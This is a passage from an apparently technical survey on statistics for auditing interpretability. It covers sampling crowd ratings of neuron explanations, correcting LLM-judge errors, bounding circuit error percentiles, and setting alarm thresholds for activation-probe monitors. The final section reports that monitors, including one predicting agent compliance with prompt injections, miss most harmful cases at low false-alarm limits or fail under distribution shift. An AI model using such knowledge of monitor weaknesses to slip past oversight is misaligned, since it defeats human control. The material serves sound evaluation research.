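The average saving thus depends heavily on the concepts that SigLIP detects almost perfectly. When SigLIP's detection is close to chance, guided sampling has almost no advantage, and the researchers attribute the small remaining advantage to drawing more images with strong activations. For cases where no cheap model is available, they also tried a proposal based on activations alone, which did much better than uniform sampling but not as well as the version with SigLIP.

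### Failures with almost no chance of selection

A proposal can also give an estimate that is precise but wrong. Suppose a method fails on 100 of the 50,000 images, a rate of 0.2%. A proxy detects 50 of the failures and gives each a 1% chance of selection per draw, so they make up about half the sample. Each of the other 50 has a one-in-a-billion chance. In a sample of 180, about 90 draws are detected failures, each with a weight of 0.002. The estimate is therefore about 0.1%, half the true rate, with a 95% margin of about 0.015 percentage points. The sample contains no sign of the error, because the other 50 failures are almost never drawn.

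The estimator is still unbiased, meaning its average over all possible samples is correct, but an auditor has only one sample. In about one sample in 110,000, one of the hidden failures is selected, and its weight of 20,000 pushes the estimated failure rate above 11,000%. If the hidden failures had no chance of selection, even the average would be wrong.

The uniform part of the mixture prevents such extreme weights. It gives every image at least a fifth of its natural probability of selection, so no weight can exceed 5. In the researchers' simulations, including a uniform part reduced the error by around 10%, and the exact share made little difference. They chose a share of 0.2 because it worked best for samples of about 200.

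Even with this protection, 180 draws from the mixture in the example would have only a 3.5% chance of including a hidden failure. A 95% chance would require about 15,000 draws. On average, only 36 of the 180 draws come from the uniform part, and 36 uniform draws with no failures rule out only failure rates above 8%. An auditor who wants an upper bound that holds even if the proxy is poor therefore needs many more uniform draws than one who wants a good estimate on average.

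### Errors by the raters

The calculations so far assume correct labels. Oikarinen and colleagues hired raters with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, and still estimate that a rater errs on about 23% of images. If a concept appears in one image per 1,000, a rater who labels 1,000 images would correctly select 0.77 images on average and wrongly select 230, which is about 300 false positives for every true one. A majority vote among three independent raters lowers the error rate to about 13%, but still leaves about 155 false positives for every true one.

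Guided sampling shows raters many more images with the concept, so a larger share of their positive answers are correct. But reweighting to the natural frequencies restores the weight of the false positives, so the weighted share of positive answers from single raters would still be about 23%, compared with a true share of 0.1%. If rater errors are unrelated to the activations, they would also make a true correlation of 0.5 appear as about 0.02.

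The researchers replace the vote with a probability that the concept is present. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by (1 − η)/η for each positive rating and divides them by the same factor for each negative one, where η is the error rate. At η = 23%, the factor is about 3.3. The prior can be the same for all images (the study uses 5%) or come from SigLIP. The following table applies the rule to three ratings, with 90% and 0.1% as examples of priors SigLIP might supply.

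| Prior probability | 3 of 3 positive | 2 of 3 positive | 1 of 3 positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every image | 66% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 90% from SigLIP | 99.7% | 97% | 73% |
| 0.1% from SigLIP | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

A majority vote would treat every image in the middle column as containing the concept, whereas the rule requires strong evidence for a rare concept. With a prior of 90%, though, SigLIP's prior outweighs two of the three raters. SigLIP's mistakes reduce precision when it selects images, but when it supplies the prior, they change the labels and can bias the result.

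The uniform prior is fairly safe for correlations. Oikarinen and colleagues found little difference between priors of 2% and 20%, which they attributed to correlation being insensitive to the scale of the labels. But that scale does affect a failure rate: if an auditor adds up the probabilities to count how many images contain a concept, a higher prior produces a higher count.

The rule also assumes that raters err independently and equally often on every image. Some images and concepts are harder than others, but a version with separate error rates for each image did slightly worse, perhaps because nine ratings are too few to estimate them. Better raters would help more. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the Mechanical Turk raters scored 0.40 in a validation test, while three of the researchers scored 0.77 on a sample from the same test. In the main study,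 the raters scored 0.27 for one network and 0.19 for the other. Part of that disagreement came from labels such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which one explanation method sometimes produced and which no rater can look for in a photograph.

### Costs and rankings

The main study covered five explanation methods and 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. It used 180 images per label and three ratings per image, which cost $2.16 per label and $2,160 in total. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that uniform sampling with majority voting would need 40 times as many ratings for the same error and cost about $90,000. They attribute a factor of about 13 to how the images are chosen and about 3 to how the ratings are aggregated. In their simulation, combining their aggregation method with uniform sampling still took 25 times as many ratings as the full design, so without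 guided sampling, aggregation reduced the number of ratings by a factor of only 1.6.

An earlier version of the study appeared at a 2025 workshop as *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. The 2025 preprint reported larger savings, with about 30 times fewer images and a further factor of 5 from aggregation. With 90 images and two raters per label, it put the cost at $720, down from $108,000. The later figures supersede these and lower the claimed overall saving from 150-fold to 40-fold.

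The next table shows the average correlations from the main study. Their standard errors range from 0.005 to 0.021.

| Explanation method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, uniform prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
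| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. The researchers think this is because it was the only method designed to explain the whole range of activations. MAIA and DnD, which use language models to write descriptions, concentrate on strong activations and often produce labels that are too specific. No method did well in absolute terms, although a few individual neurons were explained well. One neuron in ViT-B-16, with a correlation above 0.5, appears to be active only on ibex and mountain goats.

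The size of Linear Explanations' lead depends on the prior. With the SigLIP prior, it was significantly better than every other method. With the uniform prior, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not significant in either network (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43). The version of Linear Explanations in this comparison also uses SigLIP to make its labels, so the same SigLIP error could affect both a label and its score. Linear Explanations still ranked first with a prior from the newer SigLIP 2, but the two SigLIP models are closely related. In a separate test without raters, its labels were also the best for finding neurons that could classify new image categories, but on one of the three datasets the margin over CLIP-Dissect was only 0.001.

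More ratings per label might not settle this, because the standard errors also reflect differences between neurons, and each network contributed only 100 neurons. The significance tests treat the scores of two methods as separate samples, although both methods explained the same neurons. Comparing the scores neuron by neuron would probably be more precise.

Human ratings may not be worth collecting on a small budget. In the validation data, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label without SigLIP, or 100 ratings per label combined with a prior from SigLIP. Human ratings with a uniform prior were most accurate only above about 1,000 ratings per label.

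### Correcting the errors of a language-model judge

Many evaluations use a language model as the rater, and it makes errors too. If investigators know how often it errs, they can correct the measured rate. Let θ be the true failure rate, q₁ the judge's sensitivity (the share of failures it flags) and q₀ its specificity (the share of correct cases it passes). As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, the share of cases the judge flags is

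p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a calibration set that both people and the model have labelled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of comments from scientific reviews as similar or dissimilar. On 164 calibration pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1% sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (96.8% specificity). The study then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. It calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole papers, because pairs from the same paper are not independent, and varied the sensitivity and specificity to reflect the small calibration set.

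The correction is much less useful for rare failures. A judge with the same error rates would flag about 3.2% of correct cases. If it flagged 3% of all cases in an audit, the corrected failure rate would be negative. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the estimate as

Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

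where n is the number of cases the judge labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of correct and failing cases in the calibration set. Increasing n shrinks only the first term. For small θ, the second soon dominates, because almost all cases are correct and the audit depends on knowing exactly how often the judge wrongly flags them. With 94 correct cases for calibration, the standard error is at least 2.2 percentage points however many cases the judge labels. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 44,000 correct cases labelled by people.

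The same labeling effort could go directly to a random sample. Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a judge is a better use of the human labels. With a large calibration set and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, it is better for failure rates between 17% and 83%. For a failure rate of 1%, sensitivity and specificity would both have to exceed 99%. Roughly, the judge has to make errors less often than the method it is checking. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

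The judge's error rates may also differ between the methods it evaluates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises a judge's quality as J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is the denominator of the correction. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about eleven. When Fiedler used one calibration for two models, the estimated difference between them was confidently negative although the true difference was positive. An audit that compares two interpretability methods should therefore calibrate the judge separately for each.

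Another estimator, prediction-powered inference, starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the judge's flag rates on the large sample and on the human-labelled one. Fiedler found this approach more stable at low J, because the multiple can be close to zero when the judge is poor. But it requires the human-labelled cases to represent the target population. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid even if failures are more common in the calibration set than in the target population, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

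*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. A version that does this separately for high- and low-confidence judgments reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest reductions when there were few human labels. The method allows some bias to reduce variance, so a low mean squared error does not by itself give a valid upper bound on the failure rate.

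For rare failures, it is often better to use the judge to choose which cases people label. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, the judge has the error rates of the GPT-5.4 example, and people can label 600 cases. If the judge has labelled a very large sample, the correction gives a standard error of about 0.88 percentage points. Having people label a simple random sample of 600 gives 0.41. If they instead label 300 cases the judge flagged and 300 it did not, weighting each group by its share of the population gives about 0.22. The judge's errors then make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, as with SigLIP's selection of images.

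### From images to text

These formulas also apply to inputs other than images, but the measured savings come from two image classifiers. Text would need a different proxy, such as a small language model that estimates how well a passage fits a label. Its accuracy may vary widely between labels, because passages about goats are probably easier to recognise than passages in which someone is being evasive. Activations alone could guide the selection, but they wouldn't help choose among the many passages on which a feature is inactive.

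A typical SAE feature is also much rarer than an ImageNet category. On average, a pool of 50,000 passages would contain fewer than five that activate it, so the proxy would have to score a much larger pool. A text version should also sample whole documents instead of tokens, and calculate the weights for those documents.

Reading also takes longer than looking at pictures. The Mechanical Turk raters needed about 15 seconds for 15 images. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that lay raters may favour simple descriptions over ones that require expertise, and they suggest hiring experts for specialised subjects. A label about drug interactions, for example, would need expert raters.

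Using a model as the scorer avoids these costs. In EleutherAI's "fuzzing" test, for example, the model judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate a feature. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, object that such scores mix the quality of the feature with the quality of the explanation and of the scoring. Human ratings of a subset would help separate the scorer's errors from problems with the feature or the explanation.

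The ranking of explanation methods may also change for SAE features. Oikarinen and colleagues expect methods based on language models to do better on these features than on ordinary neurons, because strong activations describe the features more completely. Their design covers only claims about which inputs activate a neuron, so a claim about how the neuron affects the network's output requires a different test.

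## Bounding the worst percentiles of a circuit's error

To test whether a circuit produces a network's output, researchers run the circuit without the rest of the network and compare its output with the full network's, usually by averaging the difference over many inputs. The average can hide inputs on which the circuit fails badly, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argued in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They looked at the upper percentiles of the error instead, and calculated how many inputs are needed to bound a given percentile.

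### Running a circuit without the rest of the network

Most language models are transformers, in which each component adds its output to a shared stream that later components read. A circuit is a set of connections between components. Deleting all the other connections would give the circuit inputs unlike any it normally receives, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use resample ablation. They take a clean input, such as "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", and a corrupted input, which fills the same template with other words. They first run the network on the corrupted input and record its internal signals. They then run it on the clean input, but replace the signal on every connection outside the circuit with the recorded one. If the circuit performs the task by itself, the output should still be "Tiffany".

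This task is indirect object identification (IOI). In the greater-than task, the network completes a sentence like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. In the docstring task, it names the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. Earlier researchers had published circuits for IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small, and a circuit for the docstring task in a four-layer model.

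The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the circuit's output is from the network's. If the full model gives the next token t a probability of M(t), and the circuit gives it C(t), the divergence is

D = Σ M(t) · ln[M(t) / C(t)].

The divergence D is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it has no upper limit. When the model gives nearly all the probability to one token, D is roughly −ln of the probability that the circuit gives that token. A divergence of 0.59 then corresponds to a probability of 55%, 2.49 to 8%, and 5.15 to 0.6%.

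### From sorted draws to an upper bound

To calculate a failure rate, an auditor must first decide how large a divergence counts as a failure. For a percentile bound, the auditor instead chooses a rate, such as 1%, and looks for a divergence that no more than 1% of input pairs exceed.

Let x_p be the true percentile, so that a share p of all pairs has a smaller divergence (p = 0.99 for the 99th percentile). Draw n independent pairs, sort their divergences, and take the k-th smallest as the bound. This value is too low only if at least k of the n draws fall below x_p. Each draw does so with probability p, so the number that do has a binomial distribution, and

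Pr(k-th smallest ≥ x_p) = Σ (from i = 0 to k − 1) of C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i),

where C(n, i) is again the number of ways to choose i draws out of n. The formula holds whatever the shape of the distribution, including one with a long tail. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso set k to (p + ε)n, rounded up, and call ε the margin. The table gives their sample sizes and the value that serves as the bound in each case.

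| Percentile | Confidence | Margin ε | Draws needed | Value used as the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 | Largest |
| 95th | 95% | 0.01 | 1,282 | 52nd largest |
| 95th | 99% | 0.01 | 2,437 | 98th largest |
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 | 6th largest |
| 99th | 99% | 0.005 | 1,736 | 9th largest |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 31,236 | 16th largest |

In the first row, the bound is too low only if all 59 draws fall below the 95th percentile, so the zero-failure formula applies again.

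The margin is measured in percentile rank, not in divergence. With a margin of 0.005, the auditor uses the sample's 99.5th percentile as an upper bound on the true 99th. A larger margin needs fewer draws but gives a looser bound. The largest of 299 draws is also a 95% upper confidence bound for the 99th percentile, but in 90% of samples it falls between the true 99th and 99.98th percentiles. The sixth largest of 1,049 draws falls between the 99th and 99.75th in the same share of samples. The additional 750 draws tighten the bound without making it more reliable, and they matter most when the tail is long. The same calculation can set an alarm threshold for a probe.

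### The three circuits

For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs and combined every clean input with every corrupted one, for a million pairs. The original studies paired inputs more narrowly. In IOI, for example, the corrupted sentence kept the place and the object and changed only the names. An appendix reports the same test on a million independently drawn pairs matched in this way.

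| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The table gives the percentiles of the samples. An upper bound on the true 99th percentile, with a margin of 0.005, would be somewhat higher than the sample value. For IOI with any pairing, this bound would lie between 9.25 and 10.81, the sample's 99.9th percentile.

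Free pairing, which lets the place and object change, raises the mean divergence almost ninefold. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend it by arguing that changing these words should do no harm, because in the published account of the IOI circuit some components identify names, some detect the repeated name and others suppress it, whatever the place or object. Given the increase, either that account is incomplete or the mismatched signals disturb the circuit in ways that would not happen in normal use. The two pairings define different target populations, so a bound for one does not apply to the other.

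The worst inputs for IOI look harmless. Of the ten worst pairs with free pairing, four involve a kiss, two a necklace and four a basketball, from a list of only eight possible objects. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active when romantic objects appear, but the basketball pairs show that romance cannot be the whole explanation. Across the full sample, they also found that the high percentiles varied considerably with both object and place. This comparison uses the same data that suggested the pattern, so confirming the pattern would require a new sample with a set number of sentences for each object.

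In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit tends to answer "file", which does not appear in the clean input. The worst greater-than pairs combine a year late in the century, such as 1694, with a corrupted year ending in 01. This result was predictable, since few completions are correct for the late year and almost all are correct for the corrupted one.

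The divergences with free pairing should be treated with some caution, because they do not fit the outputs printed beside them. In one IOI pair with a divergence of 13.35, the circuit's most likely token is the correct name, well ahead of the next, which should give a divergence of around 1. In all ten of the worst greater-than pairs, the circuit and the model agree on the most likely answer, yet the divergences exceed 5. The matched IOI results do not have this problem. In the worst pair listed, the model answers "Stephen" while the circuit gives nearly all the probability to "Jacob", which fits the stated divergence of 7.07. The matched results are therefore stronger evidence that the IOI circuit fails on some ordinary inputs, even though their averages look much better.

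### A million pairs from two thousand inputs

The binomial formula requires independent draws, but pairs in a grid are not independent because each corrupted input occurs in 1,000 of them, or 0.1% of the total. One unusual corrupted input can therefore determine the 99.9th percentile, and ten can determine the 99th. The docstring results show how this happens, and half of the ten worst pairs in IOI also share a corrupted input.

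uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge the problem and propose counting the grid as 1,000 independent draws. For the 99th percentile and a margin of 0.005, this gives a confidence of 93.4%. They regard this as an underestimate. There is a good reason to think so: one can divide the grid into 1,000 sets of 1,000 pairs, with no input occurring twice in a set. Each set is an independent sample, and the share of the whole grid above any cut-off is the average of the shares in the sets. An average like this varies no more than a single set does. But if the divergence depended only on the corrupted input, all the sets would give the same share, and the million pairs would be worth exactly 1,000.

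Less variation does not by itself guarantee the 93.4% confidence, because the exact binomial formula may not hold for an average of dependent samples. The Chernoff bound, a cruder formula, does hold for such averages, but it guarantees a confidence of only 79%. For independent draws, it would require 1,937 draws instead of 1,049.

A sample of 1,000 independent values is too small to bound higher percentiles with high confidence. Even its largest value is an upper bound for the 99.9th percentile with just 63% confidence. The grid's 99.9th and 99.99th percentiles therefore describe only these particular inputs.

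Getting a bound from a grid also takes a million runs of the circuit, plus 2,000 runs to record the signals. An auditor who instead draws 1,049 fresh pairs needs about three runs for each, or some 3,150 in total, and gets the full 95%. The grid is more useful for finding patterns, because it shows whether a high divergence comes from the clean input, the corrupted input or the combination.

### What later studies found

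Later work has made circuit errors harder to interpret, because a high KL divergence can reflect the replaced signals around a circuit as well as the circuit itself. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size by their average divergence and by how often they gave the model's own answer on new prompts. Among circuits from four automatic discovery methods, the circuit with the lower divergence matched the model's answer less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of comparisons. They attribute part of this to the replaced signals, which change the inputs to the circuit's own components. When they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 such cases, 96 of the rankings reversed.

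On the other measure, the published IOI circuit matched the model's answer 99% of the time. But the evaluation used only 100 prompts per circuit, with three corrupted inputs per prompt. Even with no errors on 100 prompts, the true failure rate could still be 3%.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) conclude in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that extremely poor scores on single inputs are largely benign and often result from how the error is calculated. They study a common measure that divides the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect and takes the distance from 1. If the model's effect is 0.02 and the circuit's is 0.08, the error is 3. If the effects are 0.80 and 0.86, the difference is the same but the error is only 0.075. KL divergence does not divide by the model's effect, and a circuit that answers "Jacob" instead of "Stephen" is plainly wrong. Still,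 their result is a good reason to read the worst outputs before trusting a high percentile.

Averaging ratios can also hide errors, because values above and below 1 cancel out. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the IOI circuit on sentences that also repeat the indirect object's name. The model's preference for the correct name fell much more than the circuit's did, so the ratio of the circuit's preference to the model's rose from 0.895 to 1.285. A circuit with a ratio of 0.7 on half its inputs and 1.3 on the other half would have a perfect average of 1, but a percentile of the absolute error would reveal the problem.

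The result also depends on which connections the test keeps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models and evaluated each in two ways. Keeping every outgoing connection of the circuit's components, instead of only the selected ones, raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used the stricter test, which keeps only the selected connections.

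All these tests start from a fixed circuit, but discovery methods produce different circuits from different data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled the data and repeated the search. Two of the resulting circuits shared on average 56% of the connections found in either. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the circuits' answers differed from the model's on 44% of inputs. A percentile bound on one circuit is therefore weak evidence about the next circuit that the same method finds. For a claim about the method, the sampling unit is the discovery dataset, and Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling it at least 100 times. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead aims to guarantee that limited changes to the dataset leave the circuit unchanged.

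More faithful circuits tend to be larger. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), the faithfulness of IOI circuits in an ordinarily trained model levels off after 85% to 90%, and closing the remaining gap takes a much larger circuit. This fits the suggestion in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that components outside a circuit may handle edge cases. Training networks to have few nonzero weights helps, but the circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) still fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from any input the explanation treats as equivalent.

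### Percentile bounds, searches and proofs

Choosing whether to report a mean, a percentile or a maximum is partly a choice about what faithfulness means. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) identifies differences in how criteria combine many comparisons as one reason they disagree about the same explanation.

A percentile bound suits an auditor who wants to know how common large errors are. It needs about a thousand independent draws, at three runs each, and works for a network of any size that the auditor can run. But it does not limit how large the errors in the top 1% can be. If one pair in a million produces a disastrous error, 1,049 draws have a 0.1% chance of including such a pair. The bound also applies only to the sampled population. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that ablation supports claims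 only about the chosen intervention on the prompts tested. The IOI sentences draw on eight objects, so a bound for them does not cover sentences that use any other object.

A search looks for large errors directly. Taking the maximum of a million random pairs is a weak form of search, and a targeted search can change an input step by step to increase the error. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used paraphrases to attack SAEs and similar networks that stand in for parts of a language model. In the most affected layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left only about eight or nine of an SAE's 20 strongest features in place. (Some of the change may come from the model itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of these replacements.) Each large error found is a concrete example that researchers can inspect and perhaps repair. However,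 a search gives only a lower bound on the worst error and does not show how often such errors occur. If it finds no large errors, the attack may have been too weak.

A formal proof covers every input in a specified set, including those that neither sampling nor search would find. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averages 99.92% across the models. A shorter proof, which uses an explanation of how the model works, needs about four million times fewer operations and guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy. Even shorter proofs guarantee about 70% or less. Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof must assume the worst case, and these assumptions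 accumulate across components.

Such a proof need not be about the worst case. This one shows that the failure rate over all inputs is at most 4.7%, with no sampling error. A random sample would give a tighter bound, since two failures in 3,000 draws put the rate below 0.21% at 95% confidence. The proof is more valuable where even a small chance of a wrong bound is unacceptable, or where the proof's shortness is used to test the explanation.

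Other proofs address the worst case. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched for circuits in small image classifiers and required each circuit's output to stay within a set tolerance of the full network's for every small change to the given images. All their circuits met this requirement, compared with 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by testing sampled inputs alone, depending on the dataset. On one dataset of small photographs, the guarantee increased the average time per circuit from 0.23 seconds to about 50 minutes, though the circuits were only slightly larger.

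For language models, the guarantees still cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff certify an upper bound on the difference between an SAE's output and the activations it should reproduce, for all activations in a region around a sentence and its paraphrases. Retraining the SAE to reduce this bound lowered it by about 90%. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stay among the strongest for every input in the region. To extend the guarantee to the whole model, the region certified for each layer must contain everything the previous layer can produce, and in one layer of GPT-2 the certified region is still about five times too small.

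## Setting an alarm threshold for a probe

A probe gives each input a score, and anyone who uses the probe as a monitor must decide how high a score has to be to trigger an alarm. The ranking method that bounds a circuit's worst errors also works here. It ranks the scores of harmless inputs and puts the threshold near the top. In October 2026, Gao audited thresholds chosen this way in four settings, and none of the monitors met all the requirements for a valid alarm.

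### Why AUROC does not give an error rate

A probe can produce a score for every token, but an alarm usually concerns a whole prompt, conversation or task. The operator therefore needs a rule for combining the scores, such as taking their mean or maximum, and a threshold for the combined score. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms and more misses.

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Oikarinen and colleagues used the same measure, under the name AUC, to grade SigLIP. The AUROC averages over all such pairs, while an alarm depends only on which inputs score above one threshold.

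Two probes with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of harmful inputs at the same false-alarm limit. Suppose one probe scores 8% of harmless inputs above every harmful input and the other 92% below every harmful input. Its AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that keeps false alarms to 5% has to lie among the top-scoring harmless inputs, so the probe catches no harmful inputs. Suppose a second probe scores 92% of harmful inputs above every harmless input and the other 8% below every harmless input. Its AUROC is also 0.92, but it can catch 92% of harmful inputs with no false alarms.

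AUROC and detection can move in opposite directions. Gao retrained a refusal-predicting probe to concentrate on the range where false alarms are rare. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at a 10% false-alarm limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. The method is unproven, because Gao had already seen the test results, and a version for a 5% limit lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Anthropic chose a larger safety margin for the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 than it had for earlier models, accepting that they would block more harmless requests so that it could be more confident they would catch harmful ones. Gao starts from a limit on false alarms and asks how much a monitor can detect within it.

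### A threshold with a guarantee

The rule needs m independent negative units that played no part in training the probe. Sort their scores from highest to lowest, call the r-th highest T_r, and raise an alarm only when a new score exceeds T_r. The share of new negatives that exceed it, q, depends on which negatives happened to be in the sample. By the same reasoning as for the circuit percentiles, q follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution if no scores are tied, and ties can only make false alarms rarer. Therefore

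Pr(q ≤ u_r) ≥ 0.95, where u_r is the 95th percentile of Beta(r, m − r + 1).

Gao chooses the largest r for which u_r is within the false-alarm limit. If even u_1 exceeds the limit, Gao sets no threshold and the monitor raises no alarms.

The minimum number of negatives comes from the case r = 1, where the threshold is the highest negative score. This threshold is too low for a 5% limit only if all m sampled scores come from the lower 95% of the distribution, so the zero-failure formula gives the minimum, which is 59 negatives for a 5% limit and 29 for a 10% limit. With 93 negatives, the number that allows one failure, the second-highest score can be the threshold for a 5% limit.

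A small sample of negatives makes the threshold strict. If the threshold is the r-th highest score among m negatives, an average of r/(m + 1) of new negatives exceed it. With 59 negatives, the threshold is the highest score and the average is only 1.7%. With 372, the threshold can be the twelfth-highest score, and the average rises to 3.2%. The stricter threshold also misses more positives. Although 59 negatives are enough to set a threshold, how many positives it will catch can't be estimated from negatives alone.

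### Four monitors tested

Gao's four settings differ in what the monitor predicts. In Models Under Pressure, it predicts whether an input is high-stakes. In a test based on data from LASR, it predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, and it does so before the model starts its answer. In AgentDojo, it predicts whether an agent will follow instructions planted in a tool result. In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts whether an agent will fail a task in customer-management software. The table shows the main activation monitor in each setting.

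| Setting | AUROC | Calibration negatives | False alarms / detection, 5% limit | False alarms / detection, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.945 | 69 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| LASR refusals | 0.934 | 372 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 0.803 | 100 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.874 | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

Before looking at these rates, Gao had required at least 80% detection at both limits. No monitor met this requirement, even those that combined activations with features of the text. The combined monitor for Models Under Pressure had an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64.2% of high-stakes inputs at the 5% limit.

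The widest gap between ranking and detection came from another AgentDojo monitor, which averages activations over the whole request instead of reading only the last token. Its AUROC was 0.92, but it detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit. By the zero-failure formula, its true detection rate is below 7.6% with 95% confidence. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the AUROC is measured on single attempts and the detection rate on cases of up to ten attempts. For the main monitor, both figures are measured on cases. Its AUROC was 0.80, and it detected two of the 38.

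At the 10% limit, AgentDojo had the opposite problem. The calibration data put the main monitor's false-alarm rate below 8.9%, but in the test it raised false alarms in 14 of 75 negative cases, or 18.7%. A monitor that used only text and one that combined text with activations each raised 15, or 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the main monitor would have had a 0.17% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms. The two sets contained different user tasks, so the test cases were probably harder to tell apart. The text-only monitor was affected too, so the cause is probably not specific to activations. The 95% confidence level accounts for sampling error in the negatives but assumes that the population stays the same.

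An average rate can also hide differences within the population. At the 5% limit, the text-only monitor raised two false alarms in 75 cases (2.7%). Both were in tasks involving the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14.3%.

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 negatives, too few to set any threshold, since even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate requires 29. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm. Reporting its false-alarm rate as 0% would be misleading, because it also detected nothing.

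Gao does not conclude that activation monitors generally fail. At the 5% limit, adding activations to text raised detection by 26 percentage points in Models Under Pressure and by 11 in the refusal test. The four settings are not a random sample, so their results don't indicate how common failures are. Gao had seen earlier results for the first two benchmarks. The two agent tests used one layer of one model with 7 billion parameters, and AgentDojo covered only one type of attack and had fewer than the 40 positive cases Gao had set as a minimum. The audit did not include attackers who adapt to the monitor or measure the burden of reviews and interruptions. The audit is good evidence that a high AUROC is not enough, but it contains no example of an alarm policy that succeeded.

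### From one alarm opportunity to a whole task

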